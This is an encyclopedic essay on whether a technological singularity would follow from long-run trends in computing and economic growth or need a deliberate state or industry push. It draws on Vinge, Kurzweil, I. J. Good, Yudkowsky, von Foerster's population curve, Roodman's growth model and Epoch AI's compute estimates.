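# Would a technological singularity come from steady progress, or would it take a deliberate push?

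## What the question asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee or control. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, because AI could take over the work of inventing things, including better AI. Some expect it to follow from long-run trends in computing that nobody steers. Others think a government or a group of companies would have to set out to build it for it to come much sooner, or at all. Still others doubt that either route leads there soon.

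The word "singularity" is older than the current argument. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, spoke of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not of minds greater than human ones, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. The word therefore already had two meanings, and a third was also in use.

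### Three senses of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted views of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues for the accelerating change view in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. People use each generation of technology to make the next, so the rate of change rises, and Kurzweil estimated that it doubles about every decade. The singularity in this sense is the nearly vertical part of the curve of technological progress, "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil added that growth rates remain mathematically finite, and that the curve looks vertical only to people living at today's pace.

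Vinge uses "singularity" in the event horizon sense, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outsider can see. He wrote that once technology produces intelligence greater than ours, we reach a point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrates the reasoning with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. He argues that anyone who could predict exactly where it would move could play chess as well as it did. By the same logic, nobody can predict what a mind much smarter than their own will do. Kurzweil disagrees, and thinks people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

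The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that Vinge later quoted, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good (1962) had already sketched the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and spend a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it for a cheaper and larger design.

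Whether that process runs away depends on how many further improvements each improvement in intelligence leads to. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. If each improvement leads on average to 0.8 more of similar size, the series dies out after about five in all, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the average stays above one, the series keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

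The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms, which is why Yudkowsky criticized people who blend them. For example, someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is predicting what the event horizon makes unpredictable. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take it over, which an intelligence explosion rules out.

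The meaning of "singularity" also affects what a deliberate push could do. If the singularity is a stretch of a smooth curve, a programme would have no particular machine to build, and a push could at most raise or steepen the curve. An intelligence explosion would start with the first machine able to design a better one, and somebody could spend money to reach that point early. Vinge's horizon lies at about the same point.

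Loose use of the word "singularity" has made this harder to keep straight. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Elon Musk has made the same claim, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts humanity in the "foothills". The Axios article defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. That is only the start of a process, and a much lower bar than a world nobody can foresee or control. The article also reports that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one with hardly any human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has dismissed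 the talk as "made up", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* records. These executives do disagree about the machines, but they are probably also using the same word for different things.

### What "require" could mean

Someone who says that a singularity would require a deliberate push might mean that the push is necessary, so no singularity would come without it. They might mean that it is sufficient, so a government that funded the push would get a singularity. "Require" doesn't ordinarily mean this, but anyone urging a government to spend the money has to claim something close to it. Or they might mean only that a push would bring forward a singularity that was coming anyway.

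To say that a singularity would need a deliberate push is to make a very strong claim, and some of the best-known writers on the subject reject it. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," and he thought competition would make this true even if every government understood and feared the danger. Kurzweil also leaves little room for the claim, because his law already includes effort. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it.

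The claim that a deliberate push would be sufficient has a different weakness, which is that money can't remove physical limits or make up for what nobody knows how to do. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority of participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, a programme that made those machines a thousand times more powerful would still have left them ten million times too weak.

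Most of the dispute is about timing, even when people phrase it as a dispute about necessity. Good called in 1965 for the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, but he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that an American national project with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme would produce a training run around two years ahead of schedule. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the American national security state would become heavily involved around 2026 or 2027, because the progress already under way would alarm Washington into acting.

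People who say that a singularity would require a deliberate push often have an unstated date in mind. Someone who says that AI will never reach a singularity without a Manhattan Project may well mean that it won't reach one by 2035, which is a claim about timing rather than necessity.

### Baselines and years gained

The baseline is the course events would take without the programme. A claim about timing compares the date a milestone would be reached on the baseline with the date it would be reached with the programme, and the difference is the years gained. If the milestone would arrive in 2040 on the baseline and in 2038 with the programme, the programme gains two years.

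A government programme may not bring the milestone any sooner if it merely pays for work that companies would have done on the same schedule. It could even delay the milestone if it pulls good researchers out of places where they were making good progress. A deliberate push is necessary only in the extreme case where the milestone would never be reached without it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses the same device on a larger scale. He draws a curve of the value of humanity over time, draws a second curve showing how some present action would change it (by letting us reach each point in our development a year earlier, for instance), and measures the area between them. Ord's framework and any estimate of years gained are difficult to apply because nobody ever observes both curves. Both are forecasts before a programme starts, and the curve without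 the programme still has to be estimated afterwards.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what the baseline includes. Almost any serious project gains decades over a world in which nobody works on AI, but it might gain only months over one in which several rich companies are already buying most of the chips that factories can make. For judging whether a singularity needs a special push, the sensible baseline includes the ordinary spending and rivalry of companies and leaves out only the special programme.

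### What goes into AI progress

Developers improve AI using computation (chips and the electricity to run them), algorithms, researchers, data and money. Money helps only by buying the other inputs, and some take much longer to buy than others. A company can order chips this year, but a new chip factory takes years to build, and money may not be able to buy a good idea at all.

Computation is the easiest input to count. A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model's outputs fit its training data. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also counts how many published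 models pass various FLOP thresholds, and places 10²³ well below the frontier.

Epoch AI's estimate for a national project shows how dollars turn into FLOP. At the peak of Apollo, the United States gave NASA around 0.8% of its GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Nvidia's H100 chip delivers roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. Multiplying that by three years of spending and by the seconds in a 100-day training run gives about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's own figure is close to this, at 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or nearly 6,000 times the compute used in GPT-4's training run.

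Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less arithmetic, which a count of FLOP doesn't capture. Effective compute includes this progress by multiplying training computation by the gains from better algorithms. If today's methods need a tenth of the arithmetic that a reference year's methods needed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

A boost in effective compute could produce the two-year gain in the earlier example. Suppose, for illustration, that computation and algorithmic efficiency each double every year in the baseline, so effective compute grows fourfold a year. A programme that gives its builders sixteen times the baseline's computation then puts them two years ahead, because the baseline takes two years to grow sixteenfold. In general, the years gained equal the logarithm of the boost divided by the logarithm of the baseline's yearly growth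 factor. The same boost therefore gains less time when the baseline grows faster. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixteenfold boost would gain only about 1.2 years.

A programme might instead raise the growth rate, say from fourfold to eightfold a year. The time saved then depends on how far off the milestone is. A milestone five years away would arrive 1.7 years early, and one ten years away would arrive 3.3 years early. The summary of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes much the same distinction when it lists "advancements" and "speed-ups" as separate kinds of change. An advancement shifts the curve earlier, while a speed-up makes everything after it go faster.

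This arithmetic assumes that effective compute determines when the milestone arrives. If the obstacle is scarce data, or an idea nobody has had yet, sixteen times as many chips will bring the milestone forward by less than two years, and might not bring it forward at all.

### Three sources of speed-up

If AI advances faster than an old trend predicted, possible causes include a state programme, competition between firms, and AI that helps to build AI. People often attribute the effects of one to another.

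In a state programme, a government chooses a goal and pays for it, perhaps pooling chips and researchers that companies now hold separately. The ambitious version is a crash programme, which spends far more than usual to reach a technical goal years early. In a competition, each firm spends more because its rivals do, and nobody chooses the total, so this spending belongs to the baseline even when it is enormous. If firms agreed to pool their efforts toward a single goal, that would count as a deliberate push even without a state behind it.

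*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could help build AI: a software loop, in which AI finds better algorithms; a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips; and a chip-production loop, in which AI helps make more chips. Forethought expects developers to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since each new round needs only a newly trained model. The chip-production loop has the longest, because someone has to build factories. Software improvements might be enough to accelerate progress by themselves, or progress might accelerate only once two or all three loops are running.

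Real cases mix these sources. Discovery Loop, a startup that Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues are launching, plans to use an automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures, Axios reports. Private investors and Google are backing it. The effort is deliberate and aims at AI that builds AI, but no government directs it and it would go ahead on the baseline. An estimate of what a state programme would add therefore has to exclude such efforts. The sources can also reinforce one another. A programme that reached useful research automation a year early would also get the benefits a year early.

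### The positions

According to the trend account, long-run technological progress leads to a singularity without any special programme. Kurzweil bases this view on technology's role in improving itself, and Vinge bases it on steadily advancing computer hardware and competition that nobody can stop.

On the programme account, a large coordinated effort by a state or by firms would bring a singularity much sooner, or is needed for it to happen at all. The usual models for such an effort are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon.

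The remaining view is that neither current trends nor a deliberate push will lead to a singularity soon. Some who hold it expect progress to level off as further gains get harder, and others think machines still lack something essential that neither time nor money will reliably supply.

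## The case that long-run trends lead there by themselves

Kurzweil's version of the trend account is the best known and most detailed. Even if his argument is wrong, Vinge's argument from competition could still hold, and so could the work of researchers who, since 1960, have fitted curves to thousands of years of population and economic output.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts with the idea that each generation of technology helps create the next. This feedback makes capability grow exponentially, by a constant factor each year instead of a constant amount. Successful technologies also attract more money, and Kurzweil expects this second feedback to increase the growth rate itself.

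Any particular method eventually reaches a limit. Transistors, for example, can't shrink below a few atoms. Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. But he claims that a new method takes over as the old one nears its plateau, so overall progress stays exponential. In computing he counts five methods so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, though critics doubt that a successor will always arrive in time.

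For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. He also found exponential growth in DNA sequencing, data storage and internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that his 2005 book seems to have picked examples that fit, since many technologies have not followed the law and he mentions none of them. That objection weakens the claim that the law covers all technology more than it weakens the claim about computing, which is the one that matters most for AI.

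A small model in the 2001 essay shows how the two feedbacks could produce the pattern. Let V be computing power per dollar, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Next he lets N, the amount people spend on computation, grow exponentially as well, and assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N × V. The equation becomes dW/dt = cNW for some constant c. The growth rate of knowledge is now cN, so it rises exponentially along with spending. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. (The solution he prints has an exponent that grows only as the square of time, but solving the equation does give a double exponential.)

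In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". That is about 13.5 doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, the figure he gives elsewhere in the book. This growth is very fast, but it is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, when he expected the doubling time to keep falling. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data, extended forward, gives a gain of around 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, some twenty times what he now reports. The comparison is rough because the two series don't track quite the same machines, but it looks as though computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially while its growth rate stopped rising.

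In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimates at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip delivers 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys about 1/900 of that amount. The real gap may be smaller, because the calculations he has in mind are simpler than a FLOP. If the gap is close to 900-fold, closing it would take about thirteen years at one doubling every sixteen months.

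### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's most famous date has held up much better than his hardware forecasts. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with a machine and a person could not tell which was which. He treats this as the arrival of human-level AI and has repeated the date ever since. It used to look wildly optimistic. Kurzweil recalls in the 2024 book that a 2018 survey of AI experts pointed to around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which he says put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

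The AI forecast looks good even though the hardware forecast behind it fell short. Higher spending is probably part of the reason. Kurzweil asked what $1,000 would buy, but companies don't build AI on $1,000 machines. Corporate investment in AI reached $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times the level of a decade earlier, according to figures in the same book. If this spending made up for slower price declines, the date has held up partly because firms chose to spend more, which a chart of computation per dollar doesn't show.

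The 2045 date for the singularity has a weaker basis. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then be spending a billion times that amount, $10¹², on computation each year, so each year's new machines will perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined. He puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 alone to buy that much and a single year's production of computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

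AI Impacts objects that the argument gives no reason to choose a factor of a billion. If the world starts adding humanity's worth of computation every year in the early 2030s, it is unclear why profound disruption would come only in the 2040s. The billion makes more sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. The calculation also leaves out software, although Kurzweil agreed that software was even more critical than hardware. He expected researchers to get the software by copying the brain, because brain scans were doubling in resolution every year, but he never worked out whether that would take more or less time than the hardware.

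Kurzweil's 2024 book also defines the singularity quite specifically, as the point when people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. That requires advanced nanotechnology as well as cheap computing, so superhuman AI could arrive decades before Kurzweil's singularity, or without it. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he still stood by both dates. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, he described AI as a way for people to expand who they are, and said this would continue exponentially.

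### Did the curve ignore the wars?

Supporters of the trend account point to how smooth the computing curve is. In a filmed conversation, *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil said that it went "through thick and thin, through war and peace", and that the recent recession had not affected it. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson went further in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), saying that there seems to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy" and that neither the Great Depression nor the two world wars had any meaningful effect on the trajectory. If even a world war made no difference, a deliberate push would hardly be worth trying.

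But the Second World War did make a difference. The economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, which measures computer performance over a century and a half, reports "a major break in the trend around World War II". An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, puts the gain over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold. From 1940 to 2002, computer power grew by close to 50% a year, doubling about every 1.7 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated much larger pre-war gains, but he also found that progress sped up. His *Robot* (1998) counts a thousandfold improvement from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold improvement from 1940 to 1980, and links the speedup to the electronic computers that appeared during the war.

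The curve bent upwards during the war. On a logarithmic chart spanning a trillionfold improvement, this bend is easy to mistake for smooth acceleration.

Kurzweil's position is milder than Jurvetson's. An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, treats the Great Depression as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". He finds it remarkable that so much striving adds up to a smooth line, which is different from saying the line would exist without it. Whether the line would hold if people stopped pushing, or bend if they pushed harder, depends on what sustained Moore's law, which the chart can't show.

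One of Kurzweil's favourite examples, the human genome project, suggests that a deliberate push matters. Critics calculated that the project would take thousands of years at early scanning speeds, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Kurzweil cites this as evidence for exponential trends, but the project was also large and publicly funded, with a fixed goal.

### Vinge's argument from competition

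Vinge took his dates from the same hardware trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was confident partly because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge thought the linking of people and computers was already under way and probably easier than pure AI. He noted that many of the people working on it didn't recognize it as a route to superhuman intelligence, which suggests that people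 could bring a singularity closer without aiming at one.

He argues that nobody could prevent a singularity, because every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic edge. Anyone who gives up that edge falls behind the people who don't, so a law or custom against building such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This is a good argument against the idea that a singularity would need a special programme, but it applies only if a singularity is possible at all, as Vinge said. It also gives very little indication of timing, because rivalry explains why people keep going, not how far they have to go. And it depends on there always being a "someone else". If a step costs so much that only a handful of firms or governments could take it, an agreement among them to hold back might last for a while.

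Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and the period would look like a golden age but also be an end of progress. Doubling has slowed from every year to every sixteen months, which is still far from levelling off.

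He did leave room for choice, writing that even the largest avalanche starts with something small and that people have the freedom to set its initial conditions. On this view, a deliberate push could affect what kind of singularity comes but would hardly affect whether one comes.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Growth stays finite in Kurzweil's singularity, but there is another family of models in which the infinity is literal.

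If a quantity x grows at a constant rate r, then dx/dt = rx and x = x₀eʳᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is always ln 2 / r, and x is finite at every date. Kurzweil's double exponential grows far faster, but it is also finite at every date.

If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to x, then dx/dt = ax². The solution is x = 1/(a(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. This is hyperbolic growth, and x goes to infinity as t approaches T. For example, if something of size 1 grows at a constant 2% a year, it reaches about 2.7 after fifty years. If the rate starts at 2% but rises in proportion to its size, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years, because 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50.

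If dx/dt is proportional to x raised to any power above 1, not just 2, x reaches infinity at a finite date. If the power is exactly 1, it never does. A small change in the strength of the feedback can therefore determine whether growth stays finite.

Exponential and simple hyperbolic growth are easy to tell apart in data. If growth is exponential, the logarithm of x plotted against time is a straight line. If growth is simple hyperbolic, 1/x plotted against time is a straight line that falls to zero at T.

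### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbola in this literature describes world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from the common assumption that crowding slows the growth of animal populations because individuals compete for food. They suggested that people might be different because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions and play against nature as a team. A larger population would make a stronger team, so growth could speed up as numbers rise.

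They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining, and at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the population becomes infinite. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* relates that von Foerster supposedly picked his own birthday. The serious purpose was to argue for population control, and the paper calculated that holding numbers steady would mean cutting the birth rate roughly in half.

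The date has now passed. At the start of 2026 the formula gave about 205 billion people, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

The curve broke much earlier than that, but the break was hard to see at first. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. The formula predicted only 1.7% for 1968, so the population was growing faster than predicted. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the fit and doomsday. Total population therefore still seemed to fit the formula a quarter of a century after the growth rate had started to fall. By 2020 the formula predicted growth of about 14% a year, while the actual rate was about 1%.

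This failure shows that a long and close fit to past data is poor protection against a wrong forecast. Von Foerster and colleagues had two thousand years of data and were extrapolating, by their own reckoning, only 4% beyond the last observation. They thought they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. But their error bars measured only how tightly the data pinned down the formula, and left out the chance that the process behind it would change. Through most of history, better technology ended up feeding more people, and more people came up with more technology. That changed in the twentieth century, when people in most of the world got richer and had fewer children.

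The failure of the population trend doesn't show that every trend breaks in the same way. No population could have followed that curve to the end, so it was certain to break somewhere, whereas an exponential trend in computing doesn't predict anything impossible on a particular date. Kurzweil's law also doesn't depend on birth rates. The population trend failed because technology stopped increasing the number of people as it had before, which leaves open what would happen if something other than people could do the inventing.

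Hyperbolas fitted to different data also reach infinity at different dates. The parameters in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) imply infinite population in about 2044 and infinite world output in 1979, which did not happen. In *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), the reciprocal of world output falls along a straight line from the year 1000 until about 1955. It then departs from that line, and output has since grown roughly exponentially.

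### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman's 2020 work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the most careful attempt to do this. Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought output was a better guide than population to the capacity for innovation. His series runs from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. The early figures are very rough. The compilers of one widely used set of ancient population estimates admitted, half-jokingly, that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

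Earlier researchers had drawn smooth curves through such data. Roodman built a model that includes chance, using mathematics that economists also use to price stock options. Random shocks push output up or down, and because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, they also affect later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also slows the growth that follows. The model allows growth to speed up as the economy gets larger but doesn't require it to. Roodman estimated from the data whether it does, then simulated 10,000 possible futures starting from 2019.

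Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy merely possible, but it came out as all but certain. The median date for this explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives a median of 2047.

These numbers assume that the model has the right form. Roodman tested that form by fitting the model to the data before a given date and then checking where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820 landed at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 all came out low. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted,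 and recent growth has been slower and steadier. The recent miss matters more for a forecast, because growth departed from von Foerster's curve in the same way. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can tell yet whether this one is permanent.

### Curves without causes

Critics often complain that all this work is just curve-fitting. A curve can match the past without explaining it, and then there is no reason to expect the trend to continue. Roodman compares this complaint to criticism of an early model of the US coronavirus epidemic that fitted the hump-shaped curves from Wuhan and Italy to American data without modelling how the virus spread.

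The charge is only partly fair, because von Foerster and colleagues had a mechanism in their coalitions, though a loose one. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) offers a tighter one for the years 1 to 1973. It tracks the surplus that each person produces above bare subsistence, which was about $44 a year at the start of the period. In the model, this surplus rises in proportion to population. The world's total surplus therefore rises with the square of population, and output grows even faster than population.

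Roodman goes further and derives the acceleration from textbook growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double labour, capital and skills, which by itself would double output. If it also doubles its technology, it gets twice as much from the same inputs, and output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so labour, capital, skills and technology all triple, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. If technology had stood still, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8.

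Standard models avoid the explosion because Robert Solow, who built the most influential one in the 1950s, assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. This matches the steady growth of rich countries over the past century, but it also implies that a richer society is no better at inventing things, which is hard to believe. In the 2026 version of the paper, Roodman concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

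One of Roodman's colleagues argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that growth can accelerate if more output leads to more people, because more people have more ideas. Without that link, the theory gives no reason to expect acceleration, so it is consistent with growth not having increased since 1880. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, interprets the end of von Foerster's curve the same way, and adds that AI might restore the link by letting a society turn money directly into researchers, without waiting for people to be born.

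Roodman also names AI as the most plausible channel for another economic explosion. He doesn't expect output to become infinite. New inventions take time to spread, and when he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge.

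This position is easier to defend than a date read off a chart, and it also changes the trend account's claim. The old feedback ran through farming and childbirth without anyone planning it, while the new one would run through machines that companies have to design, pay for and build. Ordinary commercial reinvestment may well be enough to sustain that feedback, as Vinge's argument suggests, but two thousand years of population data can't show this, because no earlier economy could buy machines to do research.

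Growth over the next decade should be good evidence of whether world output is following Roodman's curve. A simple version of the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. At 3% a year, output would be about $125 trillion.

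## The case for pursuing it on purpose

Like Good, most people who argue for a deliberate push expect superhuman machines to arrive eventually without one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that money would bring them sooner. Aschenbrenner expects existing trends to produce human-level AI and wants the state to run the last stage. Good and Goertzel call a push necessary for the survival of the human race, and Aschenbrenner calls it necessary for American security.

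### Good's price for an ultraintelligent machine

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He never specified the danger, though he hoped the machines might solve problems created "by microbes and men". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat connects the urgency to the Cold War and to Good's years as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Good worked out half the theory behind the Colossus computers there and saw machines help to defeat a mortal threat.

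The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". Simulating every neuron in a brain would cost perhaps $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, which was then worth $280 million, less than a three-hundredth of the cost.

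The units are a joke, but the reasoning is serious and still common. If the prize is a billion times the stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of winning is enough to justify the bet. But Good was also unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the machines might make the human race redundant. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a megakeynes would cancel the case for the bet, so the size of the stakes alone isn't enough to decide whether to hurry. It matters much more whether the machine would be, as Good put it, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

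His remark about doubling the cost suggests a better reason for a concerted effort, although he didn't use it that way. If a machine were worth almost nothing until it passed human level, and a fortune soon afterwards, companies that need a return on every step would give up halfway, and only a funder willing to pay for every step would succeed. In practice, a machine well short of human level can still be worth selling, because developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for. The sales help to pay for the next model, which leaves much less for a government to fund.

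Good knew that doubling the budget might not work. In a note to his 1962 essay, he raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size might become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can grow too large to organize. He thought such a limit was unlikely, but wrote that if there was one, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, which would have been a very different kind of deliberate push.

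Goertzel is more confident that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. He told Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that evolution doesn't produce the best thing physics allows. The cheetah is fast, but nobody thinks it's the fastest runner anyone could build, and he sees no reason why human brains should be near the limit for intelligence. This is a good argument that smarter machines are possible, but it doesn't show that the next step up would take only twice the resources.

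In 1962, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. A crash programme probably could not have achieved it by then, or even by the end of the century. Good offered no blueprint and wrote that designers first needed to understand more about the brain, or human thought, or both. His belief that the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network has held up well. But he imagined connecting the parts with tiny radio transmitters and expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that commercial processors reached only in 2000.

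He also expected the money to follow early work. He thought nobody would start designing the machine until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". He hoped that impressive work by people and computers together would start to bring in large grants by about 1980.

Good later gave up the case for hurrying. In a short autobiography written for an award in 1998, which Barrat got from Good's longtime assistant, he suspected that "survival" in his famous first sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Rivalry had worried him less in 1962, when he supposed that an American machine and a Russian one would hold a summit and decide to merge. He wanted to end up with a single machine under United Nations control. By 1998 he accepted something like Vinge's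 premise that competition makes the outcome unavoidable. If that premise is right, a deliberate push can bring the machines sooner, which Good no longer saw as an advantage.

### "If we really, really try"

Goertzel has argued for moving quickly for most of his career. He runs SingularityNET, which develops AI for computer networks that no single company owns. His 2005 book helped establish the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. In a 2006 talk he argued that a positive singularity was ten years away "if we really, really try", and he reused the slogan as the title of a 2014 book of essays.

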